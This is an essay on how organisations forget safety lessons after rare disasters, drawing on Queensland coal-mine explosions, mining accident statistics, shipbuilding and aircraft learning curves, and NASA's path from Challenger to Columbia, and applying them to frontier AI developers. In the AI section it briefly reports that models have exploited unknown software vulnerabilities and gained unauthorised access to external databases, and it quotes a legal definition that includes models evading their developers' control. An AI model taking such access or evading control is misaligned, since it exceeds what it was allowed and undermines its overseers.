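# How organisations forget rare disasters, and whether frontier AI developers are prepared for one

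## What does it mean for an organisation to remember a failure?

Organisational forgetting is the loss of a lesson that an organisation once acted on. American coal mines are an example. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) analysed more than two decades of federal accident records and found that, on average, a mine was much less likely to have another fatal accident for about two years after one. The improvement then wore off, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as it had been before the accident. Madsen told Brigham Young University, where he taught, that he "would have expected people to remember a little bit longer", though he could not establish from the records why the effect faded.

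Organisational memory is whatever an organisation retains from its past and still uses. In an often-cited 1991 article, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson located it in five places inside an organisation (individuals, culture, routines, structures and the physical setting) and one outside it, the archives that other bodies keep. According to a summary of the article in *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a guide by the software vendor Helpjuice, people add to these stores each time they make a decision and judge its consequences.

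One mine can illustrate all six. On 7 August 1994 an explosion at Moura No 2, an underground coal mine in Queensland, Australia, killed eleven men. Ten others, working on the northern side, got out within thirty minutes, and their knowledge of that half hour was memory held in individuals. Culture means the beliefs people in an organisation share, and it can preserve bad lessons as well as good ones. In *A culture of denial*, Hopkins traced the disaster partly to beliefs that led managers to discount the possibility of an explosion and dismiss the warning signs. Routines are procedures people follow without making a new decision each time, such as a protocol for reading the gas monitors or a rule on when to pull everyone out of the mine. The official investigation, the Warden's Inquiry, made recommendations on both in its *Report on an Accident at Moura No 2 Underground Mine*.

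Structure covers posts and lines of responsibility. Moura No 2 had a ventilation and fire officer, a post that can outlast whoever holds it. The physical setting also held some of the mine's memory. Crews built the foundations for the seals at the entrances to a panel (a block of coal mined as a unit) while they were still working it, so that they could close it off quickly if they had to, and those foundations stay in the tunnel whoever is on shift. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* recommends embedding knowledge in work processes or product design in this way, partly because employees then have less to remember. The outside archive includes the official report on the explosion, which anyone can download from Queensland Government's *Moura mining disaster inquiry reports* (2014), along with the reports on two earlier explosions in the same district.

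Those two earlier reports show how little an archive does by itself. In 1975 an explosion at the Kianga mine killed thirteen men, and investigators attributed it to spontaneous combustion, in which coal heats up and catches fire without an outside flame. In 1986 another explosion killed twelve men at Moura No 4, the mine next to No 2. In 1994 coal in one panel of No 2 heated up. Nobody recognised the heating or treated it effectively, and it ignited methane that had collected after crews sealed the panel. Spontaneous combustion had by then been a documented hazard in the area for nearly two decades. No single workforce at these neighbouring mines lived through all three explosions, but by 1994 one company was operating every coal mine in the area.

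Earlier inquiries into Queensland explosions had recommended better training, and the industry had responded with seminars, symposia and publications. The inquiry panel concluded that these measures had "clearly not been effective in the longer term", in a passage reproduced on the website Mine Accidents and Disasters.

A report works as memory only if somebody finds it, understands it and acts on it, and each of these steps can fail separately. The undermanager on a Sunday night shift has to know that the report exists, or at least have heard about it from someone who does. He has to recognise that the gas reading is an instance of what the report describes, which is hard if he has never seen a heating. He then needs the authority, and preferably the habit, to stop work. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, adds that complex lessons are difficult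 to write down and that there is no time to search through documents in a crisis. He expects the risk of loss to be highest when an outside inquiry draws the lesson, because the lesson must first get into the organisation and then reach the people who would use it. Moura fits this expectation rather well, though it comes from theory rather than measurement.

### Failing to learn, and forgetting

The royal commission on the Pike River mine disaster in New Zealand devoted a chapter of its report to "failure to learn". It also wrote, as quoted by Mine Accidents and Disasters, that "Institutional memory dims over time". These are different problems. An organisation fails to learn when it never changes what it does after an event, and it forgets when it makes a change but later loses it. Better upkeep of lessons therefore won't help an organisation that never adopted any.

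Definitions of organisational forgetting vary. Broekema defines it as the unintentional loss of knowledge or practices that an organisation had previously acquired, and his explanations for it include lessons that nobody ever put into effect. Under the narrower definition, which requires that the organisation once acted on the lesson, those cases are failures to learn. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because outsiders can rarely tell what an organisation knew but can find evidence of what it did in its rosters, budgets, equipment and rulebooks.

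It also yields a usable test, based on whether practice changed after the event and whether it later changed back. If practice never changed, the organisation failed to learn. If it changed and then reverted, the organisation forgot. If the change is still in place, the lesson has held so far.

The test gives a mixed answer for Moura. Practice did change after the 1986 explosion. Napier-Sewell (2025) lists a ban on flame safety lamps, a government centre for mine safety research and testing, and new training and emergency-response requirements. From about 1986, designers at Moura No 2 also moved to layouts that kept the goaf (the void left after miners take out the coal) open and ventilated, because they believed this would reduce the risk of spontaneous combustion. They were still designing panels that way in 1994, including the one where that year's explosion started, so that change had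 not reverted. But the mine lacked the ability to recognise a heating and deal with it. The inquiry panel wrote of an industry that could "lose sight of the lessons of the past" and had not maintained knowledge among key personnel. This sounds like forgetting, but showing that it was would require evidence that training had improved after an earlier disaster and then lapsed, which the panel's general finding does not provide.

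The change in practice is much easier to see after 1994. *Thirty years since Moura No.2* (2024), a mining conference paper, describes an overhaul of regulation across the Australian industry, from detailed rules towards safety management systems and risk management.

One complication is that people sometimes discard a practice on purpose. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, brought organisational forgetting to the attention of management researchers, and they also sorted its forms in an article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*. They ask whether the loss was accidental or intended, and whether the knowledge was new or already entrenched:

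| | New knowledge | Entrenched knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Failure to capture | Memory decay |
| Intended | Avoiding bad habits | Unlearning |

The coal-mine averages suggest memory decay. Failure to capture comes close to a failure to learn, since the new knowledge never took hold. The ban on flame safety lamps is a good example of unlearning. Miners had long used these lamps to test for gas, but the authorities banned them because investigators identified a lamp as one of two possible sources of ignition for the 1986 explosion.

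An organisation that reverses a practice has not necessarily forgotten the reason for it. Someone may have reviewed the precaution, understood its purpose and decided it was no longer worth keeping. In other cases, managers deliberately abolish a rule because nobody still at the organisation knows why it was introduced. Broekema describes the first stage of this, in which an organisation keeps a protocol after losing its origin and meaning. The managers meant to abolish the rule, but nobody meant to lose the understanding behind it, so for safety purposes it seems right to count this as forgetting. To detect it, an investigator has to find out what reasons people gave when they dropped the rule.

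### Why rare events are harder

A rare catastrophic incident is a failure that causes very large harm and that a given organisation seldom or never experiences. Because such failures are rare, people lack most of the experience they would ordinarily learn from.

Few employees ever witness a rare disaster. Madsen estimated that any given coal mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. If the risk is constant, the chance that a miner spends forty years at one mine without a fatal accident there is (1 − 1/250)⁴⁰, or about 85 per cent. Those who do witness one later retire or take other jobs. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. Dilution is the fall in the share of staff who lived through an event as the organisation hires newcomers, which can happen even if no witness leaves.

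Managers also get almost no feedback on whether a precaution works. If the managers of the same mine drop a precaution and so double the risk, to one fatal accident in 125 years, they still have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no fatal accident over the next ten years, compared with 96 per cent if they had kept it. Ten years without a fatal accident is therefore very little evidence about whether the precaution mattered. They could see the difference only by pooling the records of many mines, as Madsen did, and they have only one mine. They see the saving in time or money immediately. Managers in this position often come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no harm has followed so far, a gradual process that safety researchers call normalisation of deviance.

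Long gaps between crises also make organisations forget. In Broekema's account, an organisation learns quickly during a crisis and for some time afterwards, but learning then slows until the organisation forgets lessons faster than it learns them. Another crisis starts the learning again. How well the organisation copes with that crisis depends on how well it retains lessons in quiet periods and how long those periods last. If the gap is long enough, it may forget everything. Frequent crises do harm, but they also remind an organisation of what it has learned. An organisation that faces a certain kind of disaster only every few decades has to retain the lesson without those reminders.

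Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They are more common than disasters, so they can give an organisation some of the experience it lacks. But someone has to notice them and decide what they mean, and people can interpret the same event as a warning or as proof that the safeguards worked.

An organisation can also prepare. Preparedness means the plans, people, authority, equipment and practice that exist before an incident in order to detect it, stop it and recover from it. It shows whether the organisation remembers past failures. An emergency plan may record a phone number, for example, but preparedness also requires someone to answer it at three in the morning. Some organisations seem to manage all this unusually well. They are called high-reliability organisations, which means they run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards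 would suggest. Broekema gives nuclear energy and health care as fields that need them. The label calls for some caution where accidents are very rare because, as the mine arithmetic shows, a few years without one are weak evidence of safety.

### What would count as a catastrophic AI incident

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, legally defines both this term and catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property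 damage or loss, in a single incident. (A California Assembly committee analysis records that an earlier draft put the number at more than 100 people.) The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could get in much the same form from sources other than frontier models, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A catastrophic AI incident is an event in which such a risk is realised. The Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency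 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

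These thresholds are high, and much can go wrong below them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) points to models that have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under the Californian definition, such an intrusion is a catastrophic incident only if the deaths, injuries or losses pass the statutory figures. If it could have done serious harm but did not, it is a near miss, and what the developer changes afterwards can be judged by the same test as what changed at Moura.

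## How quickly do the lessons of an accident fade?

Economists have measured forgetting most precisely in shipyards and aircraft plants, where records show how many hours of work went into each ship or aircraft. Hours per unit normally fall as a workforce gains experience. If they rise again after a slow period, the workforce may have lost some of what it knew. The basic model is

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

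where K(t) is the experience a producer can still use at the start of month t, q is the number of units it completes in a month, and λ (lambda) is the share of its experience that it retains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the producer forgets nothing, and K is the number of units it has ever built. If λ is 0.9, a ship completed last month counts in full, a ship from the month before counts as nine-tenths of a ship, and each further month takes off another tenth of what remains.

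If production stops, the producer has λⁿ of its experience left after n months, so half is gone when n = ln 0.5 / ln λ. That takes about 2.4 months for λ = 0.75 (0.693 ÷ 0.288) and about 13.5 months for λ = 0.95 (0.693 ÷ 0.0513). When λ is close to 1, small differences in it change the half-life a great deal. At 0.99 the half-life is 69 months, so an economist who puts λ at 0.97, give or take 0.02, cannot say whether half the experience is lost in about one year or nearly six.

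Experience also has a limit in the model. A producer with constant output q eventually loses as much experience each month as it gains, and K settles at q/(1−λ), which is four months' output when λ is 0.75 and twenty when λ is 0.95.

Nobody observes K directly, so researchers assume that hours per unit fall by a fixed percentage each time K doubles, then find the λ that best fits the recorded hours. Late parts or a new design can also raise hours after a slow period, and researchers who leave these factors out of the model will mistake their effects for forgetting.

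### Liberty ships and airliners

American yards built Liberty cargo ships in great numbers during the Second World War. The time it took to build one fell about eightfold as the yards gained experience, according to the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), estimated how much of that experience the yards retained. It found a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month, according to a summary by César Hidalgo that kingcnut quotes, so λ, the share retained each month, is between 0.75 and 0.85. At a loss of 25 per cent a month, a yard that stopped building would have 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

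Hours per ship change much less than K does, so a 97 per cent fall in K does not mean that workers lost 97 per cent of their skill. On the traditional learning curve for aircraft, where hours fall by a fifth each time experience doubles, such a fall would roughly triple the hours per unit, which is still a very large loss for a single year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the US National Archives and built a better dataset, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships and try other forms of the learning curve. He estimated much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 per cent, where it would take 11 months, but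 at 3 per cent it would take 23 months.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the same question with unusually good data. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, and it gave him the labour hours, which were complete for 238 of them. Annual output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft, which made forgetting easier to detect. When production is steady, a firm that learns fast and forgets a little looks much like one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing.

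Hours per aircraft fell to about a sixth of their starting level by the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, and then rose. A learning curve without forgetting fitted the first 112 aircraft well but the whole series badly. When Benkard let experience depreciate, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters, with λ, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, at 0.952. He then accounted for the L-1011-500, a shorter version of the aircraft that Lockheed introduced in the later years. Only about 70 per cent of the experience of building one version carried over to the other. This adjustment raised λ to 0.960, so some of what had looked like forgetting was extra hours spent learning a new design. At 0.960 a month, 61 per cent of the stock of experience remains after a year.

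Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that most of the remaining apparent forgetting also has other causes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, where they analysed the costs of its MD-80 airliner. In *Is forgetting a problem?*, Clement (2011) explains that the three economists added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand parts for them from unfinished aircraft on the line. The fuller model tracked MD-80 costs closely, including a rise as output increased, and the economists thought they could explain that rise without organisational forgetting. They also looked at strikes, when the ordinary workforce stops practising but managers keep working. Costs went up slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal.

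The dispute over the L-1011 itself is harder to settle. Benkard considered whether a 1977 strike or the cost of changing the pace of production explained the rise in hours, and found that neither did. He had very little data on materials. Kleiner and his colleagues had no Lockheed data on parts shortages either, so they used a stand-in variable, and forgetting then played a much smaller role. Their explanation seems plausible, since two of them had watched a similar assembly line, but a stand-in cannot show how much forgetting would remain after accounting for the actual shortages.

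| Estimate | Share retained each month (λ) | Half-life if production stops | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 0.75 to 0.85 | 2.4 to 4.3 months | 3 to 14% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's rates as Hidalgo reports them | 0.94 to 0.97 | 11 to 23 months | 48 to 69% |
| Liberty ships, lower limit in Thompson's abstract | 1 | no loss | 100% |
| L-1011, Benkard | 0.960 | 17 months | 61% |

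Organisations outside heavy manufacturing forget too. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) found forgetting among ambulance companies, and the decay of individual skills was a sizeable part of it. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* followed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains in quality. These projects are closer to safety lessons than riveting is, because somebody noticed a problem and changed a practice to fix it.

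### Why a safety lesson is not a manufacturing skill

Production skill grows through use, since every aircraft built adds to K, and a worker who has become slower finds out within days. Miners get no such regular practice in applying a rule about when to evacuate. If q counted fatal accidents instead of aircraft, it would be zero in almost every month, and K would decay in each of those months.

Knowledge can also be lost in different ways. A constant λ suits a large stock of small skills, some of which disappear every month. But a safety lesson is often a single practice, such as requiring a second signature or forbidding anyone to silence an alarm, and it stays fully in force until someone drops it. Lessons built into equipment may last as long as the equipment. The monthly rates from shipyards therefore show that an organisation can lose knowledge it once used, but researchers can't use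 them to predict how long a mine, an airline or a software company will keep a precaution, and have to count accidents instead.

### What happens after a death in a mine

Madsen's study of coal mines is the best-known attempt to measure how quickly the lessons fade. His records covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU, his university, a mine that had a fatal accident was 85 per cent less likely to have another in the next two years, but this effect was gone within about five years. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year, after which the effect disappeared.

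A fatal accident at one US mine also lowered the likelihood of one at any other mine by about 2.5 to 3 per cent. Unlike the effect at the mine that had the accident, this one grew stronger three or four years later before it tapered off. BYU suggests that tighter regulation was the likely reason, which would make sense because a new rule takes years to write and then also applies to mines that never had the accident.

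Protection at the mine does not seem to have decayed steadily, as it does in the production model. Suppose nine-tenths of it remained after two years. At a constant rate of decay, more than three-quarters would still have remained after five years, but in fact there was none. Managers and miners may have stayed alert for a while and then turned to other things.

A study of the pharmaceutical industry, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), supports this reading. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that drug firms turned their attention to safety after a serious error and later turned it away again. On this account, a firm can neglect a lesson while it still has all the relevant knowledge, because other goals compete for its managers' attention. However, attention is easier to observe than safety itself, and a firm that has turned its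 attention elsewhere may still have good procedures in place.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that the lessons of failed launches lasted longer than those of successful ones. A lost rocket brings an investigation and often a redesign, whereas a successful launch gives people little reason to record what they learned. If the result is right, the lessons of a disaster should be among the more durable things an organisation knows. But this study is the most exposed to a statistical objection that Bennett and Snyder raised later.

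### A second look at the mines

Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied the same industry with a different design. They took quarterly records for American underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and compared each mine with itself across the two years before an event, the two years after it and all other periods. They allowed for nationwide changes over time and for hours worked. They ran separate tests for disasters, which they defined as accidents with at least five deaths, and for any death at the mine itself. There were five disasters in the period, two in West Virginia and one each in Alabama, Kentucky and Utah.

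In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 80 per cent fewer deaths per hour worked than the sample average and 18 per cent fewer minor accidents. They also produced 11 per cent less coal per hour. The state had over 40 per cent more coal-mining managers, which suggests that companies were paying for more supervision. Government inspectors had not visited these mines more often. Gowrisankaran and colleagues interpret these changes as a response to incentives. After a nearby disaster, a mine owner expects more blame and heavier penalties if the next accident is at his mine, so he accepts lower output to improve safety. They estimate that the lost output cost about two and a half times as much as the added safety was worth.

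The true effect may be smaller than 80 per cent, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues acknowledge. In three of the eight quarters before a disaster, deaths in the state were already significantly below normal, and the disaster cannot have caused that earlier fall. When they looked further ahead, they found no lasting effect on accidents of any kind, so the improvement faded here too. They also found weak evidence that productivity stayed lower, which would mean that the loss of productivity outlasted the gain in safety.

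A death at the mine itself had much less effect. Although inspections rose by 31 per cent in the first year, there was no significant change in deaths, severe accidents (those that kill or permanently disable someone) or productivity. Minor accidents fell by 14 per cent in the second year.

Madsen found that a fatal accident makes the mine where it happened much safer and other mines barely safer, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The results for other mines are fairly easy to reconcile, because an accident that kills one miner gets far less attention outside the mine than an explosion that kills 29. Madsen averaged over all fatal accidents, most of which kill one person. In the later data, 197 of the 211 months in which a mine had deaths but no disaster involved a single death. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also show that web searches for "mining accident" in a state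 jumped when a disaster happened there or close by, while distant disasters had little effect.

The results for the mine itself do conflict, perhaps partly because repeat accidents are too rare to count reliably. At Madsen's average of one fatal accident per mine in 250 years, 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight repeats within two years, and a cut of 85 per cent would leave about one. Those figures are too low, because mines that have had an accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average. The underground mines in the later sample had a month with a death very roughly once in thirty years, a rate that would produce about sixty repeats, or nine after the same cut. Madsen's large percentage therefore rests on a difference of at most a few dozen accidents, and the estimate of when the protection ran out rests on a similarly small number.

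The later study probably covered even fewer repeats. The same arithmetic gives about fourteen in the two years after its 211 months with deaths, or fewer than two a quarter, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated each quarter separately. They could have missed an effect as large as Madsen's. Small numbers are a weaker explanation for the result on severe accidents, which were between two and three times as common as deaths and also showed no significant change. That result counts somewhat against Madsen's finding, or at least against the idea that his 85 per cent applies to serious injuries in general.

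The two studies also cover different mines and years. Madsen's sample starts in 1983 and covers coal mines generally, while the later one starts in 2000 and has only underground mines, which are more dangerous than surface mines. Miners who face those dangers every day may have less to learn from one more death. Accident rates also fell over the decades, so mines may already have made the cheap improvements by 2000. None of these explanations has settled the matter, and a good test would run both designs on the same records.

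It is also unclear whether memory of the disaster faded or only the threat of blame. If mine owners respond to the expected cost of an accident, safety can slip once that threat recedes, even if everyone remembers the disaster. Either way, the mine adopts precautions and then drops them, but a better archive would not help if the cause was the receding threat of blame.

### How a regression can find learning in random numbers

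Researchers who watched organisations at work, such as hospital wards, mostly reported that they failed to learn from their errors, while those who ran regressions on historical records mostly reported that organisations learned a lot. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) suspected that the regressions were wrong.

The usual method predicts whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. If the chance of failure falls as the number of earlier failures rises, the researcher concludes that the organisation learns from failure. To test the method, Bennett and Snyder simulated a history of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing regardless of earlier results. These data contained no learning, so a sound method should have found no effect.

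In one simulated history, which happened to contain six failures, each earlier failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, although the true chance was 1 per cent throughout. This false effect was strong and statistically significant, but it disappeared when the analysis included only the total number of successes and left out the failures.

We can see where it comes from by sorting the attempts into groups by the number of earlier failures. If the first ten attempts succeed and the eleventh fails, those eleven form one group, because none of them has a failure before it. The twelfth attempt starts a new group, with one earlier failure, and that group ends at the next failure. Every group except the last is therefore a run of successes followed by a failure.

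Within each group, the only failure comes when the total of successes is highest. A line through the group therefore slopes upwards, as if each success made failure more likely. The last group usually has no failure, and its line is flat. The regression takes a weighted average of these slopes, which is positive. But the chance of failure does not rise over the 1,000 attempts, so the prediction has to fall at the start of each new group. Only the total of failures changes there, going up by one. The regression gives that total a negative effect, and the researcher reports that the organisation has learned from failure. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope.

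A different problem makes the false result look statistically significant. If chance produces a few extra failures early on, they stay in a running total permanently, and later chance variation adds to them. Statisticians call this kind of series a random walk and say that it has a unit root. The usual test counts a result as significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. Chance alone ordinarily produces such a value 5 per cent of the time, but it does so far more often when one of the explanatory variables is a random walk. Bennett and Snyder repeated the simulation 1,000 times and reported false positives about half the time in one passage and nearly always in another, though the test would be unreliable at either rate.

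They propose counting only the failures among the last few attempts and leaving out the successes. They tested this on simulated data with a failure rate of 10 per cent. When the simulation included no learning, the new method gave an average effect of zero. When each failure among the last five attempts lowered the risk of failure by one percentage point, the method recovered that one-point effect.

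They then applied both methods to real records of liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. With the old method, each earlier death at a hospital appeared to lower the next patient's risk by almost 0.2 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the old method showed about twice as much apparent learning. With the new method, a death in the previous operation was associated with an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the next patient's risk, from a base of just over 1 per cent, though the margin of error was wide. A temporary decline in a hospital's performance would produce that pattern. Deaths further back had no clear association with the outcome.

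This casts doubt on the old method, but it is a narrow test of learning. The average gap between transplants at a hospital was about nine days, so the ten earlier operations that Bennett and Snyder examined cover roughly three months. An inquiry, a new protocol and the training for it could easily take longer. In the coal-mining study, the fall in minor accidents after a disaster only became significant in the third quarter. Many deaths within a day of a transplant also have more to do with how ill the patient was than with any mistake, so hospitals can learn little from them.

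### Which results the objection reaches

Bennett and Snyder list four studies as examples of the method, covering orbital launches (Madsen and Desai), railway accidents, heart surgeons and commercial airlines. They did not rerun any of them, and they say that extra variables or other adjustments in a given study may reduce or remove the problem. Until somebody repeats the launch analysis with a better method, its claims that organisations learn from failure at all and that these lessons outlast the lessons of success are both in doubt.

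The depreciation formula may partly reduce this problem. A unit root arises because old entries keep their full weight for ever, and a λ below 1 makes their influence die out. Studies that discount old experience should therefore be less prone to false certainty, although with λ at 0.99 the difference would hardly show in a short record. It is not clear that discounting also removes the induced slope.

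Bennett and Snyder offer their four examples only as a sample, so Madsen's coal-mine study could have the same problem even though it is not among them. His main results concern the time since an accident, which is closer to the recent window that Bennett and Snyder recommend than to a lifetime total. But a regression on totals that discount older accidents could support similar statements, so his 85 per cent figure is worth reanalysing too. The same caution applies to the drug-firm study, which is also not among the examples.

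In their disaster study, Gowrisankaran and colleagues marked the quarters before and after each event and used no running totals of successes and failures, so neither fault arises in the way Bennett and Snyder describe. The shipyard and aircraft studies avoid the induced slope because each unit adds one to the total, however many hours it took. But in those studies, other causes of rising hours can look like forgetting, as Thompson and Kleiner's group showed.

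There is therefore good evidence that lessons fade. Fading appears in coal mines under two quite different study designs, in the attention of drug firms, among ambulance crews and in the quality projects of car-parts suppliers. No single statistical fault would produce it in all of these. The true amount may be small in some places. Thompson's shipbuilders may have forgotten nothing, and the liver transplants show little sign of a lesson that could have faded.

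The speed of forgetting is less certain. Estimates for the Liberty ships alone range from a half-life of ten weeks to no loss at all, and better data produced slower estimates. For safety lessons, the most specific estimate is still Madsen's, in which protection begins to weaken after two years and is gone by about the fifth. That estimate is based on small numbers of repeat accidents in one industry. A manager deciding how often to repeat an emergency drill could reasonably treat two years as a warning to keep the interval short, but it would be a mistake to treat five years as a known expiry date or to assume that a lesson is safe until then.

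## How do organisations lose lessons they once learned?

Accident counts can show that a mine became dangerous again within five years, but we need case histories to learn what happened inside it in the meantime. People who write case histories usually know the outcome, which makes each lapse look more obvious than it was at the time. We therefore need to ask the same questions of every case that we asked about Moura: did practice change, did it change back, and what reasons did people give?

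### Precautions that come to look like waste

Trevor Kletz was a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he argued that similar accidents recur in the same company about every ten years, as the people involved move to other jobs. His best-known remark, "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on," inspired the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database*.

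Suppose an explosion leads a chemical plant to require an hour of extra valve checks before each start-up. The people who saw the explosion know why the checks exist, but over the next ten years they change jobs, and their successors inherit the rule without learning the reason for it. The checks find nothing, either because they work or because the fault is rare, and nobody can tell which. Then a manager who has to save money asks why start-up takes so long, and nobody knows. He reasonably concludes from the evidence he has that the checks are wasteful, so he drops them. Nothing goes wrong for several years.

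A ten-year gap between similar accidents does not prove that a company forgot a lesson, because it may never have adopted the precaution. In a discussion of Kletz's book, Antony Anderson describes escalator fires on the London Underground, which averaged twenty a year from 1958 to 1987. Staff called them "smoulderings", and managers failed to learn from them because they did not carry out the recommendations that followed earlier fires. To show that a company forgot, an investigator needs evidence that the precaution existed, the decision that ended it, and a record of what the people who made that decision thought the precaution was for. Macleod reports Kletz's claim that the people involved in the latest accident did not know the earlier lessons. This is the right kind of evidence, but people under investigation have a reason to say they did not know.

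NASA, the American space agency, left a much fuller record of removing precautions. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven, and a presidential commission led by William Rogers called for stronger safety oversight. Early in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), from the official report on the loss of a second shuttle, NASA was reacting to a perception that it had overcorrected after Challenger and that layers of inspection had bloated the safety programme. That perception may have been partly right, since an outside review in 1994 found that the early savings came mainly from efficiencies that did not significantly affect the programme.

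The later cuts met more resistance. At Kennedy Space Center, where crews prepared shuttles for launch, a team of NASA engineers and a team of contractors checked each other's work. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to give up these checks to save money. He admitted that they were expensive but thought nothing had done more for the shuttle's success. The following year NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor and dropped tens of thousands of government inspections. Unlike the people who remember in Kletz's account, Garcia had not left. He knew exactly what the checks were for but had no power to keep them.

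### From Challenger to Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the causes she identified were production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Under the design specification, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. When it first did, engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. From then on they treated such damage as expected. Each safe flight with a little more damage widened the range they regarded as normal, because they were now comparing each flight with earlier flights instead of with the specification.

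In January 1985, a space shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas burned past an O-ring in one of its boosters and reached the backup ring. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected O-rings, but the work got low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. It returned a year later, and on the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. NASA managers challenged them to show that a launch would be unsafe, which they couldn't do without that data. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

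NASA spent 32 months redesigning the boosters and changed much else besides. The Columbia board's account makes it possible to follow the main changes separately:

| Change after Challenger | What had become of it by 2003 |
|---|---|
| New design for the booster joint | Still in use |
| Control of the shuttle programme moved from Johnson Space Center to headquarters | Back at Johnson from February 1996 |
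| Safety office at headquarters, July 1986 | Never had the direct authority that the Rogers Commission wanted |
| Many layers of inspection before each flight | Under pressure from 1991, with large cuts under the contract of October 1996 |
| NASA stopped describing the shuttle as "operational", like an airliner | Managers still planned as if launches could keep to a timetable |

Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued against giving control back to Johnson Space Center and resigned when he lost. He said that NASA had run the programme from headquarters for ten years without a mishap. This was weak evidence, for the same reason as in the coal-mine example. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had put the shuttle's reliability at 97 to 99 per cent per flight. At that reliability, the shuttle had a 7 to 42 per cent chance of completing 87 safe flights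 in a row, as it did between the two accidents. That record could not show whether the reforms had worked or whether it was safe to undo them. Even so, a senior NASA official testified in September 2001 that the agency had cut the risk by more than a factor of five.

Insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the heat-resistant tiles, which the specification did not allow. Engineers came to treat the strikes as a repair job and labelled them "in-family", meaning within their experience. NASA had introduced that label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but one effect was that foam strikes got less. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than similar earlier events, and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight.

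Columbia launched in January 2003, and foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers asked for military photographs of the damage. Managers blocked an early request and then told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, which was hard to do without them. Analysts estimated the damage using a computer model far outside its tested limits. The safety representatives at the meetings listened and agreed. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

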